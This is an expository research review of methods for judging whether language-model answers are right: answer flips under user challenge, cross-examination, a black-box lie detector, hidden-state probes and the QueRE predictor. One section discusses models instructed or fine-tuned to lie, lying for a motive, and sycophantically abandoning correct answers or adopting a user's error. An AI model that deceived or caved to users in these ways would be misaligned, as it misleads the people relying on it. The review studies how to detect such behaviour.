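In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each model did a classification task, such as answering a multiple-choice science question or deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source. A scripted user then challenged the answer with one of five messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that the user's teacher had said the answer was wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

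All ten models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, so whether a model abandons its answer is some evidence of whether that answer was right. The first two columns below give the rates that Laban and colleagues reported for four of the models. The other columns are calculated from those rates and each model's average starting accuracy, so they are approximate.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Wrong before the challenge | Wrong among changed answers | Wrong among kept answers | AUROC |
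|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | 12% | 28% | 9% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 79.7% | 29% | 37% | 16% | 0.62 |
| Claude 2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | 25% | 30% | 18% | 0.58 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 0.51 |

By Bayes' rule, a change of answer multiplies the odds that the first answer was wrong by the second column divided by the first. For GPT-4 that ratio is about 2.9, the highest of the ten models. But GPT-4 first gave more than seven right answers for every wrong one, so most of the answers it changed had been right. Discarding every answer it changed would remove 92 right answers in every 1,000 answers and only 35 of the 116 wrong ones. For PaLM the ratio is 1.3, so a change of answer is almost no evidence that the first one was wrong.

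A more forceful challenge mostly made the models abandon more answers, both right and wrong. When asked "Are you sure?", they abandoned 24.8% of right answers and 36.4% of wrong ones. Adding "I don't think so" in front raised the rates to 54.4% and 68.9%, which widened the gap between them by only three points. The gap depended more on the task. It was 21 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but under three when the models checked summaries.

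These rates also depend on training, so those from 2023 are a poor guide to how a current assistant will react. Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on artificial dialogues in which half the challenges were justified, and the accuracy it lost when challenged fell from 9.5 points to 3.8. They point out that a model trained never to change its answer would lose no accuracy. Its reaction to a challenge would then be useless as evidence of whether its answer was right.

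Newer studies have varied the design. *Certainty robustness* (2026), a benchmark built on the same kind of challenge, separately records whether the model keeps or abandons a right answer and whether it corrects or repeats a wrong one. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenges only right answers, using a model-written argument for a wrong option. This measures how stable right answers are, but predicting correctness also requires knowing how often the model changes wrong ones. *Second Guess* (2026) repeats a multiple-choice question without any objection, adds "I don't know" among the options, and treats any change of answer as an abstention. This avoids hinting that the answer was wrong, but adding an option also moves the others, which might itself change some answers.

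*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the user's objection from any replacement answer offered with it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. A bare objection ("I think that's wrong") then turned 71 of the 119 right answers wrong and only 12 of the 81 wrong answers right. Tran did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, so these figures do not show how often the model abandoned a wrong answer. When asked to answer again and keep its answer unless it was sure of a mistake, the model changed five right answers to wrong ones and corrected none.

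Suggesting an answer had a large effect even without an objection to the model's first answer. The model corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70%) when given the correct answer, and replaced 77 of its 119 right answers (65%) with wrong ones when given a plausible wrong answer. Because it accepted correct and wrong suggestions at such similar rates, its giving way is weak evidence about whether its first answer was right.

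Offering the model a chance to abstain was more informative. Tran took the answers that had stayed right or stayed wrong after one re-ask, continued the chat, and told the model to reply ABSTAIN if it was not confident. It abstained on 94% of the 81 wrong answers and 62% of the 114 right ones. Of the roughly 48 questions it still answered, its earlier answer had been right on about 43, or 90%, compared with 58% of the full set. However, these were only a quarter of the questions.

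### Asking questions that should expose a contradiction

A cross-examiner in court asks a witness about surrounding details, hoping that a false statement will conflict with one of them. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. One model, the examiner, generates questions about a claim made by another, the examinee. The same model can fill both roles under different prompts, which ensures that the examiner has no knowledge the examinee lacks.

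The examinee first phrases its answer as a full statement, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". The examiner writes questions to test the statement, and the examinee answers them. In this example, the examinee replied that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage. After the replies, the examiner may ask follow-up questions, for at most five turns. It must then call the claim "correct" or "incorrect", and any other verdict counts as a rejection. An examination took six or seven questions on average.

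In the strongest version, Cohen and colleagues examined each claim three times and rejected it if at least two of the examinations went against it. With ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) in both roles, 82% to 87% of the rejected claims were wrong. They compared this with asking ChatGPT directly, yes or no, whether it was sure its claim was correct. The table gives the share of wrong claims each method caught and the share of right claims it rejected. The second share is calculated from the published precision, recall and error rates.

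| Questions | Claims that were wrong | Direct question: wrong caught / right rejected | Cross-examination: wrong caught / right rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | 19% | 25% / 1% | 76% / 3% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 18% / 1% | 81% / 4% |
| Natural Questions (real user queries) | 47% | 29% / 4% | 76% / 14% |
| PopQA (simple facts) | 54% | 36% / 12% | 84% / 15% |

The cross-examination's verdict, treated as a two-valued score, has an AUROC of about 0.81 to 0.88, far better than any of the FlipFlop reactions. The direct question did poorly for a different reason than in FlipFlop, where GPT-3.5 abandoned more than half of its right answers. In the cross-examination study, a model from the same line almost never withdrew a right claim on the three easier sets, but it also stood by most of its wrong ones. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed as well as the wording, but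 it shows how much a model's reaction can depend on how the user asks.

Part of the gain may come from repetition rather than clever questioning. In about 60% of the 96 examinations that Cohen and colleagues read by hand, the examiner had simply reworded the original question, which is close to sampling a second answer. Their baselines did not include agreement among sampled answers, which would have been the natural comparison. Three examinations use around 20 questions, and the same number of queries could produce a sizeable sample of answers.

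"LM vs LM: Detecting Factual Errors via Cross Examination" attributes a large share of its method's performance to the follow-up rounds. With GPT-3 as both examiner and examinee, the full method's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on Natural Questions was 78.0, compared with 68.3 without follow-ups. But the full method takes a vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, the follow-ups added only 0.2 points on that dataset and at most four on the others. Voting over three examinations added between four and ten points.

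Cross-examination is less likely to catch a mistake that fits with the model's other beliefs. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. One such claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When the examiner asked how many it has, the examinee again said eight, so no contradiction appeared.

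### Lies and honest mistakes

Cohen and colleagues also told the models to invent false answers and then cross-examined those. ChatGPT, again with three examinations, rejected 98.6% of the invented answers to TriviaQA questions, compared with 80.8% of its own mistakes. It also rejected a larger share of the invented answers on the other three datasets. A model can often still give the right answer when questioned about a falsehood it stated on request, which creates the contradiction, but it may be unable to do so after a real mistake.

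The distinction matters for reading *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a lie detector. The paper counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt, so a mistake about something the model does not know does not count. The 2024 conference version narrows the definition further, to falsehoods that the model states when it has an incentive to.

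Asking the model outright whether it just lied does not work, since GPT-3.5 never admitted it. The detector instead asks the same 48 yes/no questions whatever the suspected lie. Of these, 24 are about lying or the previous statement ("Does it feel bad to say things that aren't true?"), 10 are about plain facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and 14 have no clear answer, including one in an invented language. Each question is asked directly after the suspect answer, and the conversation is reset before the next, so the replies cannot influence one another. A logistic regression then takes the 48 replies, coded as 0 or 1, and gives the probability that the answer was a lie. Probes use the same kind of regression, but on a hidden state instead of replies.

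Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the weights on answers from GPT-3.5, half of which were truthful and half of which were lies it had been instructed to tell. The 48 questions included "Are you sure?", which received one of the smallest weights in a detector that used only the 24 questions about lying.

On new questions from GPT-3.5 the detector separated lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. They then applied it to other settings without refitting:

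| Setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | above 0.99 |
| Four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B, four fine-tuned versions | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five fine-tuned versions | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie, such as selling a phone with a poor battery | 0.76 |
| User suggests a wrong answer | 0.42 |

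Using the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the written reply raised the last figure to 0.74. The setting for that figure is also the closest to ordinary use, because nobody tells the model to lie and it goes along with the user's error.

The detector probably picks up a tendency to keep lying more than anything about the particular statement. Across many prompts, its output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model lied when answering later questions. The factual questions worked well when the model was lying about everything, but their AUROC was only 0.71 when it was told to lie about only one topic. In that case, the other two groups of questions still scored 0.99 or more when the detector used log-probabilities, so habitual lying about plain facts can't be the whole explanation. In *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*,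 JanB, a co-author, suggested that the questions might measure something like an intention to lie in the future.

There is little evidence on how the detector handles honest errors. Pacchiardi and colleagues took models that were answering truthfully, replaced their correct answers with false ones by hand, and found that the detector still gave a low probability of lying. They did not report an AUROC for this test. The test also used questions the models could answer, so it shows how the detector treats false answers inserted by hand, not how it treats a model's own mistakes. The training data also separated lies from mistakes, because the lying examples came from prompts chosen so that GPT-3.5 usually kept to its false answers and did not imitate a speaker who had merely made a mistake.

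If the detector works as intended, it should classify honest errors as truthful, so an AUROC near 1 for lies is not evidence that the same weights can predict correctness. The general design might still work with new weights. QueRE fits them to ordinary right and wrong answers and checks whether irrelevant text works as well as real follow-up questions.

Later results on lie detection are mixed. In an informal replication, *my first post* (2024) found that the detector worked about as well on GPT-4o as on GPT-3.5, but that the two models needed very different thresholds. Pacchiardi and colleagues had also noted this problem, which AUROC does not reflect. Choosing the threshold for a new model requires labelled lies from that model. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites a 2025 benchmark, Liars' Bench, on which detectors failed to generalise across types of lie.

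*Did you lie?* (2026) tested the unrelated-questions method again, with 50 questions and log-probabilities, alongside detectors that read internal states. It also found that an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to behaviour such as having secret goals on 17% to 27% of yes/no questions about hidden objectives, depending on the dataset. A yes/no follow-up about honesty can therefore raise false alarms.

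### Following a probe through the conversation

The other confidence scores may also change as the conversation continues. Tran tested this with a linear probe on the hidden states of each answer, averaged over its tokens. Tran trained the probe to predict whether the first answer was right, then applied it without retraining to the answer the model gave after the next user message. If the probe detected truth, its score should rise when the model corrected an error and stay low when the model repeated one.

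On Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose by an average of 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model gave another wrong answer after being asked the same trivia question again. It rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and it fell when a user talked the model out of a right answer. Tran concludes that the score on this model tracks the answer the model keeps rather than whether that answer is true.

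Some of the rise first measured could be an artefact, because the probe had been fitted on these same questions. It separated the first answers perfectly, so the scores for wrong answers started near 0 and could hardly go lower. Tran therefore refitted the probe so that it scored only questions it had not been trained on. The rise on repeated errors was then 0.32 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39), and no probe trained on shuffled labels matched it. Llama-3-8B gave some support, with a smaller rise of 0.20, but the pattern did not hold up on Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B or Phi-4.

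Tran also compared how well four scores ranked right answers above wrong ones before and after a user argued for a wrong answer. These AUROCs are for 195 trivia questions on Qwen2.5-7B, with the probe scored on held-out questions:

| Score | First answer | After the misleading message |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
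| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

Three of the scores were almost equally good on the first answer, but only P(True) stayed good after the challenge. Stated confidence improved but remained badly calibrated, averaging about 0.3 below the model's accuracy. For this model, anyone combining a probe with follow-up questions should therefore read the hidden state at the first answer, before any follow-up.

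Before generating any data, Tran predicted that the frozen probe would be better than stated confidence at judging answers after misleading persuasion. In the pilot, the probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, and in the held-out comparison above it did worse than stated confidence.

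## Training a predictor on the answers to many follow-up questions

QueRE (Follow-up Question Representation Elicitation) has the same general design as Pacchiardi and colleagues' lie detector but predicts whether an answer is right. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) described the method in full in their NeurIPS paper, *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*. Sam and Finzi had presented an earlier version in a workshop paper, *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries*.

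### From an answer to a score

The model first answers the question greedily, which means that it picks the most probable token at every step. A program then puts about 50 yes/no questions to it. Each one starts afresh from the original question and answer, as in the lie detector. The model doesn't have to write out a reply, because the program reads the probability that the next token is "yes", as a share of the total for "yes" and "no":

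z_j = P(yes | question, answer, follow-up question j)

Each of these probabilities is one feature. Using them keeps information that the lie detector lost by coding replies as 0 or 1, which would give a "yes" with probability 0.55 the same value as a "yes" with probability 0.99.

QueRE adds two confidence features, which are the probabilities of "yes" to "Will you answer this question correctly?", asked before the model answers, and "Do you think your answer is correct?", asked afterwards. The second question is a slight rewording of the one used for P(True). On closed-ended tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed set of options, the features also include the probability it gave each option.

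A logistic regression turns the features into a score s = σ(w·z + b). Suppose there were only three follow-up questions, with these invented values:

| Follow-up question | P(yes) | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you think your answer is correct? | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.104 |
| Would you change your answer? | 0.15 | −2.0 | −0.300 |
| Are you capable of generating poetry? | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.480 |

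The products add up to 1.284. Adding the intercept b, which is −0.5, gives 0.784, so the score is σ(0.784) = 0.69. If the probability of "yes" to the second question were 0.60 instead of 0.15, the total would fall to −0.116 and the score to 0.47.

Sam and colleagues fitted the weights on up to 5,000 labelled answers for the two smaller LLaMA3 models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and on 1,000 for LLaMA3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They tested on up to 1,000 further questions from each dataset. They fitted the regression with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which include a penalty on large weights.

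They also balanced the regression so that the right answers as a group counted as much as the wrong ones. This has little effect on the ranking but shifts the scores. If a model gets only 20% of questions right, a balanced score of 0.69 corresponds to a probability of about 0.35, because balancing removes a factor of 0.2/0.8 from the odds. Anyone who wants to read the score as a probability has to multiply the odds by that factor or recalibrate on labelled answers. Sam and colleagues report a lower ECE for QueRE than for a predictor built on answer probabilities in almost every case, but this compares it with only one baseline.

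### Questions that have nothing to do with the answer

Nine of the follow-up questions are hand-written, and most of them are variants of "Are you sure?". GPT-4 wrote the other 40 when asked for short yes/no questions that would get a language model to explain its behaviour. Going by their wording, only four of the 40 refer to the answer the model has just given, for example "Do you think your answer could be misunderstood?" Most ask about the model in general:

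- "Do you use encryption to secure data?"
- "Are you capable of generating poetry?"
- "Can you detect sarcasm in text?"
- "Do you have a personality?"

The correct reply to a follow-up question such as "Can you write poetry?" doesn't depend on whether the model has just named the right capital of Australia. If the model described itself accurately and consistently, its probability of answering "yes" would be the same after every answer, and the question wouldn't help a classifier tell right answers from wrong ones. Such questions can help only because the probability shifts a little with the preceding text.

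Sam and colleagues tested this by replacing the questions with unrelated sentences, also written by GPT-4. One begins "Winds whisper through the ancient forest". Such a sentence can't be answered yes or no, but the model still assigns some probability to "yes" as the next token, and the regression can use that probability. They compared sentences and questions on SQuAD (questions about a short passage), Natural Questions and HaluEval (a test of whether a reply contains a hallucination). The sentences usually did worse than the same number of questions, but they still helped predict correctness, and in some cases they did better. With LLaMA3-8B, the sentences sometimes did as well as the questions when enough of them were used.

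The replies serve as measurements of the model's state after it reads the question and its answer. They can help predict correctness even if they are false and the model has no insight into itself. The sign of a weight is therefore a poor guide to how the model works. A large weight on the encryption question would only mean that the probability of "yes" rose or fell with correctness among the training answers, once the other features were taken into account.

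It is less clear what the state contains. The model reads the whole text before each follow-up question, so its replies could reflect the topic or the answer's length or style, as well as any doubt about the facts. A predictor could raise its pooled AUROC by detecting questions about obscure people. The main QueRE experiments use one greedy answer per question, so this cannot be checked by comparing answers to the same question, as Xi and colleagues did. The experiments also lack a baseline classifier given only the answer's length or the question's words, which would show how much of the signal is visible in the text itself.

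Trying to choose better questions made little difference. Sam and colleagues had GPT-4 write one set of questions meant to be as varied as possible and another full of near-repetitions, then tried both on LLaMA3-8B with Natural Questions and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). The varied set was not reliably better. Questions that look different to a person may affect the model in much the same way, while two phrasings of "Are you sure?" may affect it differently.

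The same features also show which model produced them. They separate GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUROC of 0.998 on both SQuAD and BoolQ. They distinguish LLaMA3 models of different sizes, and copies of the same model run at different numerical precisions.

### Free-text questions

On Natural Questions and SQuAD, QueRE separated right answers from wrong ones very well for the LLaMA3 models but only moderately well for the GPT models. The table compares its AUROC with the AUROC from using only the question "Do you think your answer is correct?"

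| Model | Natural Questions, one question | Natural Questions, QueRE | SQuAD, one question | SQuAD, QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-3B | 0.819 | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.958 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.850 | 0.948 | 0.793 | 0.949 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.798 | 0.953 | 0.782 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.603 | 0.671 | 0.582 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.606 | 0.665 | 0.508 | 0.709 |

For the LLaMA3 models, the single question accounts for much of the predictor's performance. On SQuAD with LLaMA3-3B it reaches 0.922 alone, and all the other features add less than 0.04. In the remaining LLaMA3 results, they add about 0.10 to 0.16. For GPT-4o-mini on SQuAD, the single question is no better than chance, and nearly all of the 0.709 comes from the other features.

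Whether the model has seen its answer matters a great deal. When the LLaMA3 models were asked "Will you answer this question correctly?" before answering, their probability of "yes" predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56 on these two datasets. Kadavath and colleagues had to train a model to make P(IK) informative, and this weak result suggests that asking is a poor substitute for that training.

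QueRE had a higher AUROC than every other method, including those that read internal states, in all ten of these comparisons. The answers used for fitting and testing came from the same dataset, which is the easiest setting for a trained predictor.

### Maths and programming

Sam and colleagues report results for the two GPT models on reasoning tasks from GSM8K and from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct.

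| Task and model | One question afterwards | Sampling agreement | Semantic entropy | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 0.453 | 0.523 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 0.547 | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.732 |
| CodeContests, GPT-3.5 | 0.424 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.680 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.792 |

For GPT-3.5, the single question scores 0.424, which is below 0.5, so the model gave "yes" a slightly higher probability after wrong answers than after right ones. A trained predictor can use this signal by giving it a negative weight. But reversing it would only raise the score to 0.576, so the rest of QueRE's advantage must come from the other features.

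The sampling baseline looks too weak. Xiong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.927 for agreement among five answers from GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, while the table gives 0.523 for the same model family and dataset. This may be because the baseline here compared complete worked solutions, which rarely match word for word, rather than only the final numbers. Semantic entropy is less sensitive to differences in wording, which would explain why it did so much better than plain agreement for GPT-3.5. The prompts, model versions and graders may also differ between the papers. But if sampling can reach 0.9 on these problems, someone with black-box access can do better than QueRE's 0.775.

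### Questions with fixed options

On closed-ended tasks the program can grade an answer simply by checking which option the model chose. QueRE's AUROC then varied more by task than by model:

| Task | LLaMA3-3B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
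| DHate (is this message hateful?) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| HaluEval | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| WinoGrande (fill a gap with one of two nouns) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The predictor fails almost completely on WinoGrande, where an AUROC of 0.53 or 0.54 is barely distinguishable from guessing. With 1,000 test questions, 300 of them answered wrongly, an AUROC at chance has a standard error of about 0.02. The follow-up questions may not be the cause, since methods that use the LLaMA3 models' internal numbers reached at most 0.60.

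On HaluEval, Sam and colleagues also tried several of Xiong and colleagues' prompts that ask a model to state its confidence. With LLaMA3-8B, all of these prompts scored between 0.49 and 0.51, while QueRE scored 0.68.

On the GPT models, QueRE's closest competitor was a classifier that used only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which OpenAI's interface returns. This classifier needs no follow-up questions, and it did better than QueRE in five of the ten closed-ended comparisons, though never by more than 0.04. QueRE beat the other black-box methods in 23 of the 25 comparisons in this group. It lost once to a form of semantic uncertainty and once, by less than 0.001, to answer probabilities.

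Most of those other methods produce a single score, and fitting a weight to a single score can't change its AUROC except by reversing the ranking of the answers. QueRE's advantage over them therefore comes from having more features to combine, and it needs labelled answers to learn how to combine them. A harder test would compare QueRE with a classifier trained on all the scores that take little compute, such as stated confidence, sampling agreement, answer probability and answer length.

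A predictor with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. On BoolQ with LLaMA3-8B, QueRE's AUROC was 0.84, but its precision in flagging wrong answers was 0.446, so more than half of the answers it flagged were right. With LLaMA3-70B the precision was 0.591. Balancing right and wrong answers in training probably contributes, since it makes a classifier more likely to call an answer wrong when wrong answers are rare. A user could raise precision by flagging only the answers with the lowest scores, but would then miss more errors.

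### Why QueRE did worse on GPT models

QueRE's average AUROC on Natural Questions and SQuAD is 0.94 for the LLaMA3 models and 0.68 for the GPT models. On the five closed-ended tasks, the average is 0.74 for the LLaMA3 models and 0.68 for the GPT models. So the gap is large only when the model writes its answer as free text. The experiments don't isolate the cause, so the explanations below are conjecture.

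Grading is one possible explanation. On SQuAD, an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly. If a GPT model tends to reply in full sentences, the grader will mark many correct answers wrong, and no measure of the model's doubt about the fact can predict those errors. By the earlier formula for grading errors unrelated to the score, a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.675 if half of the answers marked wrong were really right, which is in the range QueRE scored on these models.

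For the LLaMA3 models, the same grading could instead raise the AUROC. A small model may sometimes ignore the requested format or keep writing after it has answered. The grader would mark these answers wrong, and they would be easy to recognise from the text alone. This could explain why the results are near chance before the model answers and high afterwards, but the results fit equally well with the model recognising a false statement once it has written it down.

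Exact matching probably does not explain the whole gap, because the gap is just as large on Natural Questions. There the grader accepted any of several valid answers, and the prompt included worked examples that would have shown the model what form of answer to give.

The replies may also be less informative. A heavily trained chat model may have a stock reply to "Do you have a personality?" and give it nearly all the probability whatever came before, so the feature would hardly vary. The OpenAI interface adds to the problem because it returns only the five most likely tokens, which may not include both "yes" and "no". The GPT models came much closer to the LLaMA3 models on closed-ended tasks, where they received the same kinds of follow-up question, and this is some evidence against the explanation. But the features for those tasks also include the option probabilities, which may partly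 explain the smaller gap.

The size of the training set explains little of the gap between the GPT and LLaMA predictors. The GPT predictors were trained on only 1,000 labelled answers, but so was the one for LLaMA3-70B, which reached 0.953 on Natural Questions. An easy way to test whether grading explains the gap would be to regrade the existing free-text answers with a judge model, checked against a sample of human labels. If the gap shrank, exact matching would be largely responsible for it.

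The GPT results are probably the better guide to what users of commercial models would see, although both GPT models are old and neither reasons at length before answering.

### The number of questions and the cost

Sam and colleagues drew random subsets of the follow-up questions and refitted the predictor on each. AUROC generally rose with the number of questions, but each additional question helped less, and about 50 seemed enough for good results. Many of the questions may measure nearly the same thing, which would explain the diminishing returns.

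All the follow-up questions can run in parallel, so asking 50 takes little longer than asking one, though it takes more computation. A server that stores its processing of the original question and answer only has to process each follow-up, about ten tokens long, and generate one more token. For a long worked solution or a computer program, this takes far less computation than generating ten more answers to measure agreement, but for a two-word answer, sampling ten more may well take less. A user who pays by the token and cannot reuse the stored processing pays for the original question and answer 50 times.

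The researchers' runs took roughly a day for each model and dataset on one or two graphics cards, or four for LLaMA3-70B. Fitting the regression takes negligible time by comparison. For someone starting without labeled answers, labeling may take more work than the runs, since a person or a trusted grader has to mark around a thousand answers before the predictor can be fitted.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

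If an interface returns only text, a user can ask each follow-up question k times and use the share of "yes" replies to estimate the probability of "yes". With ten replies, the standard error is 0.16 if the true probability is 0.5. It is 0.07 if the true probability is 0.95, which is too large to distinguish 0.95 from 0.98. Ten replies would therefore not capture a feature whose useful variation is all within that range.

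Sam and colleagues prove a result about how quickly the fitted weights approach the ones that exact probabilities would give. With n labelled answers and k samples per question, the error shrinks at the rate

1/√n + √n/k

The first term is the ordinary error from having a limited number of labelled answers. The second comes from sampling and grows with n. k has to grow faster than √n for the second term to vanish, and in proportion to n for it to shrink as fast as the first.

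With 1,000 labelled answers, 1/√n is 0.03. The sampling term is 3.2 with ten samples per question, 0.32 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. The result leaves out constant factors, so these numbers show only how the terms scale. A user who took them literally and drew 1,000 samples for each of 50 questions would need 50,000 replies to score one answer.

In practice, much less sampling seems to be enough. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5's probabilities with sampled approximations on HaluEval and DHate, AUROC fell by less than two points. They drew the samples from the probabilities the interface had returned, so they simulated a text-only interface rather than testing one.

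The difference probably has two causes. First, the proof assumes that one measure of how distinct the features are (the smallest singular value of a matrix built from them) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as data accumulates. If it stayed constant, the same steps would give a sampling error that doesn't grow with n. Second, the theorem is about recovering the right weights, which is harder than predicting well. A regression fitted to noisy features and then used on equally noisy ones can rank answers nearly as well with different weights. Noise in 50 related features also partly averages out.

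### Later predictors of the same kind

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who deploys a model responsibly already has the thousand labelled answers that training requires. Even a score that needs no training must be tested on labelled answers before anyone relies on it, and those answers can be used to build a better score.

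Their method gives a classifier existing scores, such as P(True) or semantic entropy, along with features that describe how the model did on similar questions. They set aside part of the labelled data as a reference set and use an embedding model, which turns each question into a vector, to find the k questions in that set closest to the new one. For each of these neighbours, the classifier receives whether the model answered correctly and how similar the neighbour is to the new question. It also receives the mean and standard deviation of both features across the neighbours. With one existing score and ten neighbours, the classifier has 1 + 2 × 10 + 4 = 25 features.

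Like P(IK), the neighbour features depend only on the question, so evidence about the answer has to come from the existing scores. QueRE's replies contain information about both the question and the answer, and one could add them to the same classifier.

Mbacke and colleagues report that their classifiers consistently did better than the scores they started from, though no one type of classifier was best on every task. They also argue on theoretical grounds that adding informative features cannot worsen calibration. This holds for the best possible predictor, but a classifier fitted to limited data can still overfit. They may have run into this problem when they added the full question vectors as features and found no consistent improvement. They attribute this result to the large number of dimensions. QueRE uses far fewer features, about 50.

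*IUQ* (2026) also uses follow-up questions but fits them to the answer. A model writes several long responses to a prompt, breaks them into small factual claims, and then questions itself about those claims outside the original text. This is closer to the cross-examination of Cohen and colleagues than to QueRE, because it checks whether the new replies agree with the claims. It can also identify the doubtful sentence in a long answer, whereas QueRE gives one score for the whole answer.

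Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods on four models and four dataset settings. No method was best throughout, but methods that combined several kinds of signal did well under most conditions, which is encouraging for the general approach. They did not include QueRE, so their results don't check its published AUROCs.

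## Follow-up answers compared with readings of internal states

Sam and colleagues report that QueRE, which uses only a model's replies, often predicts correctness better than classifiers trained on the model's hidden states. The model computes every reply from its hidden states, so a classifier that could read all of them, with unlimited labelled answers and computing power, would do at least as well as one that read only the replies. But in practice, a classifier trained on hidden states usually reads one layer at one token and fits a linear rule to a few thousand examples. The comparisons therefore measure how much a small classifier can extract from each source, and the results depend heavily on which inputs the researchers give it.

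### What makes a comparison fair

The most common design compares the model's stated confidence with a probe that researchers have fitted to thousands of labelled answers. The probe uses internal states instead of text, and only the probe has learned from labels. If the probe predicts correctness better, either difference could be the reason.

Recalibrating the stated confidence on the same labels only partly solves this, because recalibration can lower its ECE but can't improve how it ranks answers. To improve the ranking, a text-based predictor needs several features to combine, as QueRE has. The alternative is to use no labels on either side, for example by comparing stated confidence with the probability of the answer's tokens.

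Both predictors should also use the same text. Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, train probes on the model's state after it has read the question but before it generates anything. This is a form of P(IK), so the matching text-based method is to ask the model in advance whether it will answer correctly. A follow-up question asked after the answer would have an unfair advantage over such a probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in most layers, probes had lower calibration error when applied after the model had written its solution than before.

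A fair test should also include simple predictors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with answer length, token probability and question difficulty. Early in the model's reasoning, the hidden states added little to these predictors when the test compared answers to different questions. They could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot do. The main comparisons below all pool answers to different questions, so they may partly reward a predictor for recognising hard questions.

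### The token and the layer

A model's internal state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the coast." The state at "capital" comes before the mistake, so it can reflect "Sydney" only if the model was already likely to write that name. The state at "Sydney" can reflect a conflict between the name and facts the model has stored about Australia. At "coast", the model uses the state mainly to predict what comes next, and a linear probe may find less information in it about the capital.

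Orgad and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Tran, found that signals of truthfulness concentrate in the tokens of the exact answer, which here would be "Sydney". They also found that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. A probe that reads only the end of the question or of a long response could therefore miss much of what the hidden states contain.

Averaging over all the tokens includes the answer but can dilute it. In a 100-token response, a two-token name contributes 2% of the average. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also tried probes that learn how much weight to give each token, and probes that record how features vary together across the text. Both kinds ranked answers about equally well, but the token-weighting probes were persistently overconfident. So a probe's design can change its ECE while barely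 changing its AUROC.

Researchers can easily read the wrong tokens by accident. Ghosh and colleagues found that an early version of their program kept recording after the model had started to answer, so a probe meant to use only the question also received generated text. They fixed the program and added a check at the last token of the prompt, before the first layer. The model's activations there contain no information about the question, so a probe trained on them should have an AUROC near 0.5. One combination of model and question set had an AUROC of 0.634, and they dropped it.

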